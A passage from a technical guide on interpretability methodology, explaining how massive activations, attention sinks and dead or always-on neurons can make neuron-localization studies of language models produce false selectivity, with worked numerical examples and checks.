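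A localizer that records every layer will count the same massive activation many times. In LLaMA2-7B, the values stay nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30, so dimension 1415 alone could fill 29 places in a ranking. All 29 entries come from one addition in layer 2, though a researcher might mistake their consistency across layers for evidence of an important function.

Restricting the search to MLP neurons does not avoid the problem. Oh and colleagues found that the extreme values appear in a few MLP neurons before they reach the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B, the five most extreme are neurons 2427, 198, 6412, 12657 and 591 of layer 2. Setting their input weights to zero raised average perplexity from 8.2 to 122.7. Keeping those five and disabling all the other neurons in the same MLP raised it only to 21.0.

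### Why those dimensions

The numbers 1415 and 2533 probably have no special significance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. The three largest dimensions at the token with the spike were 357, 130 and 966 in one version; 110, 345 and 27 in another; and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the version that the paper followed through training, the final top three dimensions were the largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward.

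The size of a spike depends partly on weight decay, a training setting that continually pulls weights toward zero. In a model with 51 million parameters, McClendon and colleagues found that the peak magnitude was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the weight decay would halve the peak. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and found that the largest activation was 12,275 without weight decay and 3,818 with it. The model with the larger spikes predicted text slightly worse, with a perplexity of 10.4 against 10.1, so a larger spike does not indicate a more useful unit.

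Fine-tuning usually leaves massive activations where they were. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that they had largely the same values and positions in the chat versions of LLaMA2 as in the original models. So finding the same "addition unit" in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-Chat is not an independent replication.

### Prompt length as a false addition unit

This constructed example uses real spike values. Across 100 texts, Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B at 2,556.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 141.0. Suppose this activation always falls on the first token, and the same dimension is close to zero on all other tokens. The researcher uses mean pooling on 100 sums of 8 tokens each and 100 control prompts of 12 tokens each, none with a period or newline.

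The average on the sums is 2,556.8/8 = 319.6, with a standard deviation of 141/8 = 17.6. On the controls, it is 2,556.8/12 = 213.1, with a standard deviation of 11.8. Welch's t is then

t = (319.6 − 213.1) / √(17.6²/100 + 11.8²/100) ≈ 50.

The second-largest activation was −1,507.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 83.0. The same calculation gives the opposite result for its dimension.

| Value at the first token | Mean on sums | Mean on controls | Welch t | AUROC |
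|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | 319.6 | 213.1 | 50 | above 0.999 |
| −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | −188.4 | −125.6 | −50 | below 0.001 |

The researcher would find what looks like a nearly perfect addition unit at the top of her ranking and a nearly perfect unit for the control prompts at the bottom, but neither unit responds to the content of the prompts.

A one-token difference in prompt length is enough to make a neuron look selective. With 10 tokens in every sum and 11 in every control prompt, the positive spike still gives a t of 12 and an AUROC of 0.89.

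Standardising the values against generic prompts leaves both scores unchanged. The selectivity index doesn't help either. For prompts of n_A and n_B tokens it equals

(1/n_A − 1/n_B) / (1/n_A + 1/n_B) = (n_B − n_A) / (n_B + n_A),

which is 0.2 for lengths of 8 and 12. The size of the spike cancels, and only the lengths remain.

Maximum pooling removes the effect of length on the positive spike, because the maximum is around 2,557 in both sets. It also hides all the dimension's other activity. If the dimension rose from 0 to 5 on every "+", its maximum would not change.

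### When only one set has punctuation

Matching the number of tokens does not solve the problem if the punctuation differs. Suppose all prompts now have 10 tokens, but each sum follows an instruction that ends in a period, while the control prompts have no period or newline. In LLaMA2-7B, the period adds another spike. Assume its value is 802, the third-largest magnitude in the recording, and that it varies by 5.5%, as the first-token spike does, but independently of that spike.

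| Pooling | Sums, with a period | Controls, without | Welch t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 10 tokens | 335.9 | 255.7 | 39 |
| Mean without the first token | 89.1 | about 0 | about 180 |

Leaving out the first token makes the false result stronger. The first-token spike appeared in both sets, and its variation added noise to both averages. Without it, only the period produces large values.

Last-token pooling removes the effect of length, because the score no longer includes the value at the first token (unless the prompt has only one token). It also excludes the value at a period in the middle of a prompt, but it still includes any spike at the last token. Suppose the researcher compares "Lima is the capital of Peru." with "36 + 47 =". The period is the first in its text, so a spike dimension might be 802 there and close to zero on the equals sign. The dimension would appear to respond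 to facts about countries. If she then put "Answer the question." in front of both prompts, the spike would move to that earlier period, and the apparent response would disappear.

Searches for entity units have a similar weakness. Many record a unit's value at the last token of a name. If a prompt has no start-of-text token and begins with a single-token name such as "Paris", the name's last token is also the first token of the text, which is not true of a name with two or more tokens. A localizer could then separate single-token names from longer ones and appear to have found a unit for particular cities.

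### What zero and mean ablation show

To test whether models depend on their massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues set the values either to zero or to their averages over 100 texts, at the layer where the activations first appear. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Change | Perplexity | Accuracy |
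|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing four massive activations destroyed LLaMA2-7B's performance, while zeroing the same number of typical-sized activations had no effect. Because the damage was general, a collapse in arithmetic after zeroing would not support labeling the massive activations as specific to addition, as with outlier dimensions.

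Replacing a massive activation with its average (mean ablation) would make predictions worse if later layers used its exact size as information about the input. Predictions hardly changed, so the model depends on a large value at that position but makes little use of how that value differs between texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare massive activations to a bias term, the constant b in y = Wx + b.

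Normalization helps explain why the variation matters so little. If a first token has values of 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 in two dimensions and a magnitude of 0.5 in the other 4,094, its root mean square is about 46. After RMSNorm, the next block therefore receives roughly 55, −32 and many values with magnitudes near 0.01. If both large values grow by 5.5%, the root mean square also grows by about 5.5%, and the block receives almost the same numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, the standard deviation of each large value is 5.5% of its mean magnitude, as expected if the ratio between them is fixed.

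If the researcher instead sets the spikes to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.5. The ordinary values then reach the block at a magnitude of about 1, a hundred times larger than before, so every later layer receives a very different input at the first token.

Mean ablation keeps the spikes at the same tokens and sets them to their average, so it supports only the conclusion that the model does not rely on a spike's exact size. This still undermines the addition label, which requires the unit's value to change with addition.

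*Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that disturbing dimension 2100 or 4743 of LLaMA2-13B harmed the model far more than disturbing other dimensions, and treated this as evidence about the model's linguistic competence. The reasoning above casts doubt on that interpretation, because these are the model's two massive-activation dimensions. Disturbing them may have altered a constant that all tasks depend on, which would prevent the model from writing fluent text even if neither dimension had a specifically linguistic function. The doubt does not extend to the whole proposed region, since *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) later found that other dimensions in it were also critical.

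### Models that do not need their spikes

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zero and mean ablations on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. These are some of the models' perplexities on Wikipedia text, with the start-of-text token included.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
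| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

LLaMA-2-7B reached about 9,000 here instead of infinity, but was equally useless. GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-4 barely changed. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail, although the damage tended to be worse where spikes appeared abruptly and then stayed constant.

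A spike can produce false selectivity whether or not the model relies on it. A first-token spike in GPT-2 can separate short prompts from long ones just as well as a spike in LLaMA2-7B. If ablating the unit did no harm, that would be evidence against the claim that the model uses it to add, but it would not explain the unit's high score.

Oh and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of accuracy when they disabled the whole MLP containing the most extreme neurons in Google's Gemma-2 models, but Owen and colleagues badly damaged Gemma-2-2B by zeroing the spikes in its residual stream. Disabling one MLP may leave most of the spike in place, because the large values in Gemma-2 build up over many layers. Gemma-2 is also unusual in normalizing the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with this kind of normalization, its largest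 activation was 520, compared with 3,818 without it, and its predictions were slightly better.

Leaving out the start-of-text token is a poor way to remove massive activations. It removed them from Gemma-2-9B, but the model's perplexity rose from 6.38 to 122.60. Selectivity measured without the token might not apply to the model in normal use.

Spikes can also fall on words with a clear meaning. Owen and colleagues found them at tokens including "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, so checking only punctuation marks and function words would miss some spikes. If several prompts about weather ended in "cold", last-token pooling might make a neuron with such a spike look selective for temperature.

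### Checks for massive activations

The quickest check is to plot the candidate unit's value at every token of a few prompts from both sets, including the start-of-text token if the prompts have one. A massive activation is easy to see in this plot, for example as a value of 2,500 on the first token and values near zero elsewhere, but an average over the prompt would hide it.

The researcher can then leave out the first token and every other token with a spike, and recalculate the scores. The same list of tokens works for every dimension, because a model's spike dimensions spike on the same tokens. If the candidate's high score came only from massive activations, it will disappear. McClendon and colleagues note that the same pattern occurs at lower values in small models, so the thresholds of 100 and 1,000 times the median may miss spikes there.

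To prevent this problem, both sets of prompts should have the same number of tokens (not just words) and the same punctuation in the same places. For LLaMA2-7B, the researcher could also begin every prompt with the same sentence and average activations only over the tokens after it. The first token and the first period would then fall in the shared sentence. This would not be enough for Mixtral-8x7B, where later punctuation and words such as "of" can also have spikes.

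Comparing prompts within one set can confirm the diagnosis. If 8-token and 12-token addition prompts give a t-statistic near 50, the unit separates prompts by length, since both groups require addition. A random split of the addition prompts would not reveal this, because the two halves would have similar lengths.

Excluding the tokens with spikes from the analysis does not remove their influence on the rest of the prompt, because later tokens attend heavily to them.

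## Attention sinks and the units that follow them

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao and colleagues described sinks in 2023 and found that a model could process text beyond its training length if it kept the sink tokens in memory. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) counts an attention head as having a sink at the first token if that token gets more than 30% of the head's attention, averaged over the first 64 positions.

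Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so residual-stream dimensions and MLP neurons can look selective because a head moved its attention onto or off the sink. The heads themselves are not units in the sense used here.

### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

For the current token, a head gives every visible token j a score z_j. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights,

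a_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

and the head adds Σ_j a_j v_j to the residual stream. Here v_j is the value vector, meaning what the head would copy from token j if it attended to nothing else. The weights always sum to 1. Lowering every score by 100 changes nothing, because only the differences between scores matter. A head that copies information from opening brackets must therefore still put its attention somewhere in a text without brackets.

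The first token is a convenient attention sink because every later token can attend to it. Attending to it also has little effect if its value vector is small. Gurnee and colleagues found that in a GPT-2 medium model, the median head's output from the start-of-text token was 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens. They hypothesize that the model uses this token to turn heads off.

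In an invented example, an attention head at the last token of "36 + 47 =" gives both numbers a score of 2 and both symbols a score of 0. Only the start-of-text token's score changes.

| Score of the start token | Start | 36 | + | 47 | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9% | 37.9% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 98.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The higher score almost silences the head, but each number still gets about 7.4 times as much attention as each symbol.

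Sinks may do more than turn heads off. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks adjust how much each head contributes and bias some heads toward nearby tokens.

### How a resting head creates a false label

Suppose the researcher looking for addition units puts a worked example before each sum, as in "12 + 5 = 17, 36 + 47 =", but keeps "The capital of Peru is" as a control. Many models have induction heads, which attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. At the final "=", such a head would attend to "17". The control prompt repeats no token, so the head would attend to the start token.

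If the head gives the start token 10% of its attention on the sums and 95% on the capitals, its output could be about nine times larger on the sums. This estimate takes the other tokens' value vectors to be 19.4 times as long as the start token's and assumes that all the value vectors point the same way. Activations would then differ between the two sets in the residual-stream dimensions that the head writes to and in any neurons that read them. A localizer could therefore return a group of "addition units" that all depend on one head.

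*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) shows that such a head can respond to prompts that contain no arithmetic. On ordinary text, three induction heads in GPT-2 put 79% to 97% of their attention on the start token. When a prompt contained a string of random tokens twice, the induction heads stayed on the start token during the first copy but put 84% to 93% of their attention on the expected earlier tokens during the second.

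The researcher can check for this by adding a worked example to the control prompts too, as in "Chile: Santiago, Peru:". If the supposed addition units respond at the second colon, the repeated format is probably triggering them. A head that responds to "=" itself would pass this check, so she also needs to test sums written in words.

### Neurons that switch a head off

Some MLP neurons affect how much attention a later head gives the sink. Gurnee and colleagues searched for them in the model's weights with the score

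h = w · (W_Qᵀ k)

where w is the neuron's output vector scaled to length 1, k is the vector that the head compares with its query to score the start token, and W_Q is the matrix that produces the query. A neuron with a large positive h pushes the head toward the start token when it activates, and one with a large negative h pushes it away.

They tested neuron 3594, the highest-scoring layer-4 neuron for head 0 of layer 5. They deleted the neuron's contribution to that head's input, one token at a time, and left every other path through the model intact. They used only tokens from the second half of each text, because short contexts can produce spurious effects. When the neuron had been active, deleting its contribution reduced the head's attention to the start token and made the head's output larger. They call neuron 3594 an attention-deactivation neuron, and give five more examples of neurons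 that turn heads on or off.

A researcher using a localizer could easily mislabel such a neuron. If it turned off an induction head whenever a prompt had no repeated tokens, it would be active on the prompts about capitals and silent on the sums with worked examples, so she might call it a country neuron. A neuron with the opposite effect would look like an addition neuron. Ablating it could even reduce accuracy on the sums, because the model could no longer use the worked examples. The model would use this neuron when answering the sums, but the neuron would not do the addition.

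### When the sink moves

Adding or removing a start-of-text token can change which token acts as the sink. Qwen3-4B has no such token, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that the model's massive activations fall on the first token of the text itself, which also becomes a sink. In "36 + 47 =", that token is part of the first number, so a head that attends to the sink whatever the text says would appear to select the first number, just as it would appear to select the city in "Paris is the capital of".

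If the prompts began with a start token, much of this attention would probably move to it, and the apparent preference for numbers or cities would shrink. Adding the token would also affect units that do not depend on attention. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the start token among those that recurred across their models. All of them would look selective in a comparison where only one set of prompts had the token.

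Sinks can also occur later in a text. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports them at periods, commas, newlines and words such as "the", "is", "of" and "in". The prompt "The capital of Peru is" contains three of those words, and "36 + 47 =" contains none. McClendon and colleagues found that the sink's position can differ between versions of a model trained with different random seeds.

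### Do massive activations cause sinks?

Sinks and massive activations (spikes) usually occur at the same tokens. Studies from 2026 disagree about which produces the other, so removing one does not necessarily remove the effects of both.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that spikes come before sinks. In Qwen3-4B, the MLP of layer 7 produces the spike, and a strong sink follows in layer 8. Once the spike dominates the first token's vector, that vector points in nearly the same direction for every input. Later heads therefore have nearly the same first-token key to attend to each time.

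To test this account, the researchers zeroed the dimensions of the first token's vector that normalization weights most heavily, before each later attention block. This weakened the sink but did not remove it. In a fine-tuned model, zeroing between 10% and 70% of the dimensions left accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at about 54%. Zeroing all of them reduced it to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also described a sink in layer 7, where attention runs before the MLP creates the spike, and attributed it to a direction the vector already had. The study's own evidence suggests that a stable direction matters more than extreme size.

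Sun, Canziani and colleagues agree that normalization turns spikes into nearly constant vectors that heads can use as sinks, but they found that sinks remain when a different arrangement of normalization suppresses the spikes. They attribute sinks mainly to the number of dimensions available to attention and the lengths of the training texts. A sink can therefore make a unit look selective even in a model without spikes.

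### Do sinks cause massive activations during training?

Chen and colleagues argue for the opposite order during training. Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which measure how the prediction error would change if an internal value changed. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens to later ones, and carries gradients back along the same paths. For one head, the gradient at token s's value vector is

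∇v_s = Σ_t a_ts g_t

where a_ts is the attention that token t gives to token s, and g_t is the gradient at the head's output for token t. In a text of 2,048 tokens that all give the first token half their attention, its weights in this sum total about 1,024. The average for the other tokens is about 0.5.

The first token can therefore receive a very large gradient. In trained models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Normalization scales the gradient passing back through it roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the token's vector. A massive activation makes that vector larger, which limits the gradient.

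To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by

‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a constant that each head learns. If ‖v‖² is a tenth of C, the factor is 0.09, and if it is ten times C, the factor is 0.91. Sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, so V-scale reduces their gradients most. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median ratio between the first token's gradient and the average for the next 31 tokens fell from 40.3 to 5.6. Massive activations shrank substantially, but the sinks remained and even became slightly stronger in several layers. A model with 1 billion parameters gave similar results for spikes and sinks.

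V-scale also changes the value vectors, which could have caused the difference. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model in which V-scale changed only the gradients. Spikes shrank in that model too, which is good evidence that sink gradients contribute to spikes in these models. The result does not rule out other causes, such as the Adam optimizer.

McClendon and colleagues removed the vector's large dimensions one at a time to test which part of the vector reduces the gradient. The gradient depended on the vector's overall size, not on any particular dimension, and removing the largest dimension changed that size by only about 5%. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest dimension contributes much more, and removing it would roughly halve the vector's size, based on the average values reported for that model.

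The V-scale results are compatible with the claim that spikes help create sinks in a finished model. Sinks could lead training to produce spikes, and later layers could then rely on those spikes to maintain the sinks. For a researcher testing a candidate unit, the V-scale models show that removing spikes does not necessarily remove sinks.

### Clamping spikes in three models

In trained models, Li set the three dimensions with the largest spikes either to zero or to their median for that layer after every block. The table shows the share of attention on the start token and the prediction loss (lower is better).

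| Model | Start-token attention before | After | Loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.7% | 55.0% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64.0% | 71.3% | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% | 3.2 | 14.1 |

The sink almost disappeared in Llama-3-8B but remained in the other two models. In Llama, the attention spread out over the text rather than moving to the current or previous token. Clamping random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any model.

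In GPT-2, spikes appear two layers before the sink, but the sink remained without them. This weakens the argument that spikes must cause sinks in Qwen3-4B because they appear one layer earlier.

Li attributes the difference between models to architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating queries and keys, while GPT-2 and Pythia use layer normalization. But the models also differ in size and training data, and Li tested only eight sequences. Li also clamped only three dimensions, so others may support the sink in GPT-2 and Pythia too.

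If a candidate unit in Llama-3-8B stops responding after this intervention, the cause could be the missing spikes, the missing sink or the general damage to the model. If a candidate in GPT-2 keeps responding, it probably doesn't depend on the three clamped dimensions, but its activation may still track a head whose attention moves on and off the sink.

The opposite test is to block later tokens from attending to the first one. This doesn't change a unit's activation spike on the first token, so the unit's mean-pooled activation would still vary with prompt length.

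### A looser link in hybrid models

Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear combine ordinary attention layers with linear-attention layers, which summarize earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. Su and colleagues found that sink tokens in these models less consistently had the largest activations, and that the token with the largest activation changed more often from layer to layer. Excluding every token with an extreme value could therefore miss some sinks.

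The two phenomena were still related. Su and colleagues tracked the main sink token's activation in ten hybrids with one ordinary attention layer in every twelve. Across the linear-attention layers before each ordinary one, the activation peaked in the last layer in at least 99.4% of cases, compared with 41% to 94% for non-sink tokens and 9% expected by chance.

They then zeroed the four largest values at the first token before each ordinary attention layer. Across six models, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 66.8% on PIQA, which has two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, but from 36.9% to 4.3% on a test of finding a planted fact in a long text.

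These two tests alone could make the units look specialized for retrieval. Part of the difference between the results arises because guessing gives 50% on PIQA. Measured above that level, the loss on PIQA is about 17%, still much smaller than the 88% loss on the retrieval test. Hybrids may need their few ordinary attention layers especially for retrieval, so disrupting the input to those layers could harm retrieval most even if the spikes carry no information about the planted fact.

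### Measuring attention without the sink

Before comparing prompts, the researcher needs to find the model's sinks. Su and colleagues average the attention each token receives from later tokens over heads and ordinary attention layers. They divide by the number of later tokens so that early tokens don't rank higher just because more tokens can attend to them. This average can still hide exceptions, such as the last-layer heads Li found in a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, which concentrated on a few recurring tokens other than the start token.

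She can then leave out the sink and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1:

a′_j = a_j / (1 − a_sink)

In the invented "36 + 47 =" example, excluding the sink and rescaling the remaining weights gives both rows 44% for each number and 6% for each symbol. The head has the same preference among these tokens whether or not it attends mostly to the sink. A researcher should also report the sink's share, because rescaling can make a negligible weight look important. If the sink has 99.9% of the attention, rescaling raises another token's share from 0.05% to 50%.

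Attention weights also overstate the contribution of tokens with small value vectors. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector, a_j‖v_j‖, corrects for this. Suppose the start token gets 95% of the attention, but the other tokens' value vectors are 19.4 times as long. In units of the start token's value length, the start token contributes 0.95 and all other tokens together contribute 0.05 × 19.4 = 0.97. A head that puts almost all its attention on the sink may thus get about half its output from the rest of the prompt. The calculation ignores direction, so contributions that cancel each other can still look large.

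Both sets of prompts should also begin with the same tokens, including the start token if the model normally uses one. The model then computes the same vectors for this opening in every prompt, so a sink within it cannot differ between the sums prompts and the capitals prompts. Later tokens may still attend to the sink by different amounts.

For a candidate MLP neuron, the researcher can calculate h for the heads in later layers and compare the results with the values for random vectors. If one head's value stands out, she can remove the neuron's contribution to that head alone. If the head's attention to the sink then changed, this would show that the neuron helps turn the head on or off, and she would need to find out what the head does before calling the neuron an addition neuron.

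## Dead, rarely firing and always-on neurons

An MLP neuron's activation frequency is the share of tokens in a text sample on which it activates, or fires. A frequency close to 0% or 100% can make a neuron look selective, or distort the numbers a study reports about selective neurons.

A dead neuron never fires on a large and varied sample. It cannot score high on selectivity, but it changes any percentage calculated over all neurons. A rarely firing neuron fires only a few times on the researcher's prompts, so all its firings can fall in one set of prompts by chance. An always-on neuron fires on most tokens in any text, so it also fires on most examples of whatever its label mentions.

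### Dead neurons in OPT

Voita and colleagues counted how often neurons fire in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron fires when its output is above zero. The sample had more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopaedia articles, forum posts, medical abstracts, mathematics problems and code. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired.

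All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the other neurons also fired least often, so a few chance firings are most likely to mislead a localizer there. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mainly represent simple patterns, such as particular words. A large model has enough neurons to give some of these patterns a neuron each, but not enough to do the same for the finer meanings in later layers.

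A neuron that stayed silent for 20 million tokens may still respond to something too rare to appear in them. If firings are independent, the 95% upper limit on a neuron's firing frequency after n silent tokens is about 3/n, or one firing in 6.7 million tokens here. The researcher looking for addition units has 100 sums and 100 capital prompts, which total only about 900 tokens. A neuron that fires on one token in 1,000 could easily be silent on all of them, so she cannot conclude from these prompts that a neuron is dead.

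A researcher counting a neuron's activations should also leave out the start-of-text token. Voita and colleagues excluded it from their search for token detectors because it caused most of the activations of many neurons.

### What counts as dead without exact zeros

Most recent models replace ReLU with a smooth function, such as GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)). SwiGLU is a gated MLP that uses SiLU. For an input of −2, ReLU gives 0, GELU gives −0.05 and SiLU gives −0.24. Because GELU and SiLU don't turn negative inputs into exact zeros, a researcher has to choose how close to zero an activation must be for the neuron to count as silent.

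*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) counts a GELU or SiLU neuron as dead if its activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 throughout five datasets. For a ReLU neuron, the activation must always be exactly zero. The paper tests three layers of each model.

| Model | Function | Dead in first layer | Dead in middle layer | Dead in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
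| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Singh and Sajjad hypothesize that SiLU explains the low numbers of dead neurons in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Their threshold may also contribute. SiLU's output is below −0.1 for any input between about −3.5 and −0.2, so a neuron with a constant input of −2 would count as dead in OPT and Phi-2 but alive in Llama-2. A neuron also counts as alive if a single output falls beyond the threshold. The near-zero percentages therefore do not show that these models use nearly all their neurons often.

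In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep the largest values in a layer on each token, rather than those above a fixed threshold, and set the rest to zero. They then find the largest share they can zero while the model retains 99% of its performance. In Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5, larger models generally tolerated more zeros. This measures how many neurons a model can do without on a given token, not how many are dead, because a neuron the model doesn't need on one token may matter on the next.

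In a gated MLP, h_j = σ(g_j · x)(u_j · x), the result also depends on whether the researcher records the gate σ(g_j · x) or the product h_j. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the gate is positive on 25% of tokens on average, ranging from 16% to 48% across layers. The product is positive on about 50% of tokens in every layer. Counting positive values can therefore distinguish active gates from inactive ones, but it gives very little information about h_j.

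### Three firings and a perfect score

Suppose the researcher scores neurons with the selectivity index (a − b)/(a + b), where a is how often a neuron fires on arithmetic text and b is how often it fires on control text. If a neuron never fires on control text, b is zero and the index becomes a/a, which equals 1 however small a is. Two such neurons get the same score even if one fires on a single sum and the other fires on every sum.

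LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP neurons each, or 352,256 in total. Suppose that 1% of them, about 3,523, fire exactly three times in a researcher's recordings, and that each firing is independent and equally likely to fall on arithmetic or control text. The chance that all three firings fall on arithmetic is (1/2)³ = 1/8, so about 440 neurons will look perfectly selective for arithmetic, and about another 440 for the control text.

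If she keeps the top 1% of all neurons, the 440 false arithmetic neurons can fill one in eight of those places. Repeating the search on new text removes most of them, but if each fires three times again, about 55 will have a perfect score in both searches. These false perfect scores quickly become rarer as the number of firings per neuron grows.

| Firings per neuron | Chance that all fall on arithmetic | Expected false perfect scores among 3,523 neurons |
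|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1,761 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 440 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 110 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 3 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.003 |

Real firings are often not independent. If a neuron responds to a rare word that appears three times in one prompt, all three firings fall in the same set. The chance of a perfect arithmetic score is then 1/2, as if the neuron had fired once. If all 3,523 neurons were like this, about 1,761 would look perfectly selective for arithmetic.

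AUROC and the Welch t-statistic are less likely than the index to make a rarely firing neuron look selective. Suppose a neuron has the same positive value on three of 1,000 sums and is zero on the other 997 and on 1,000 control prompts. Its index is 1, but its AUROC is 0.5015 and its t is 1.7. The mean difference is less reliable, because a value of 300 on just one of the 1,000 sums would raise their average by 0.3.

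### How dead neurons change a percentage

Studies often report the percentage of a layer's neurons that are selective, and this percentage depends on whether they include dead neurons in the total. These two layers are invented.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dead neurons | 7,000 | 0 |
| Selective neurons | 150 | 300 |
| Selective, as a share of all neurons | 1.5% | 3% |
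| Selective, as a share of living neurons | 5% | 3% |

The late layer looks twice as specialised as the early layer if dead neurons are counted, but less specialised if they are excluded. Both calculations are correct, so a study should report the number of dead neurons along with the percentage. Similarly, a localizer that keeps the top 1% of each layer would select 100 neurons from the early layer if it counts the dead ones and 30 if it does not.

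Dead neurons can also weaken the controls in an ablation experiment. If the researcher compares her candidates with random neurons from the early layer, about seven in ten of the controls will be dead. Setting a dead ReLU neuron to zero changes nothing, so ablating the controls will do little harm and the candidates will look more important than they are. Controls that fire about as often as the candidates would make the comparison fairer.

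### A large z-score for a small difference

An always-on neuron can produce very strong statistical evidence for a difference that hardly matters. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of 100,000 arithmetic tokens and on 88% of 100,000 control tokens. The overall rate is 89%, and the z-score for the difference is

z = (0.90 − 0.88) / √(0.89 × 0.11 × 2/100,000) ≈ 14.3.

A z-score of 14 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the selectivity index is only 0.011, and an AUROC based on whether the neuron fires is 0.51. If the researcher drew a token at random from the two sets combined and saw the neuron fire on it, there would be a 50.6% probability that it came from arithmetic text.

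Like the Welch t-statistic, z grows with the sample size, and it would be only 1.4 with 1,000 tokens in each set. The formula also assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same text share a topic and style, so z usually overstates the evidence.

### Labels for neurons that fire on most tokens

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives detailed linguistic labels to seven always-on neurons of the 3,072 in GPT-2 Small's last MLP. The activation frequencies come from 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

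| Neuron | Label | Activation frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 2928 | Sequential structure | 91.4% |
| 2 | Clausal continuation | 88.4% |
| 2460 | Relational embedding | 86.0% |
| 1245 | Argument structure | 85.5% |
| 2361 | Syntactic elaboration | 84.1% |
| 1831 | Discourse coherence | 81.0% |
| 2600 | Concrete reference | 79.2% |

The evidence for neuron 2 includes its firing on "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause. Even if it fired on every such word, its firing rate on them would be only 1.13 times its usual rate. If these words made up 5% of the text, about 94% of the neuron's firings would be on other tokens.

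Balogh also required a neuron's firing rate on its most responsive class of tokens to be more than ten times the rate on its least responsive class. No rate can exceed 100%, so a neuron passes only if it fires on less than 10% of some class. Among neurons that fire on most tokens, the criterion therefore identifies those with clear exceptions. Neuron 2600, for example, fires on 79.2% of all tokens but on only 1.8% of occurrences of "natural" and 3.1% of "social". These differences are large enough to make "silent on some abstract adjectives" a reasonable label. The label "concrete reference" has much weaker support, because dates, names and currency signs cannot make up 79% of the text.

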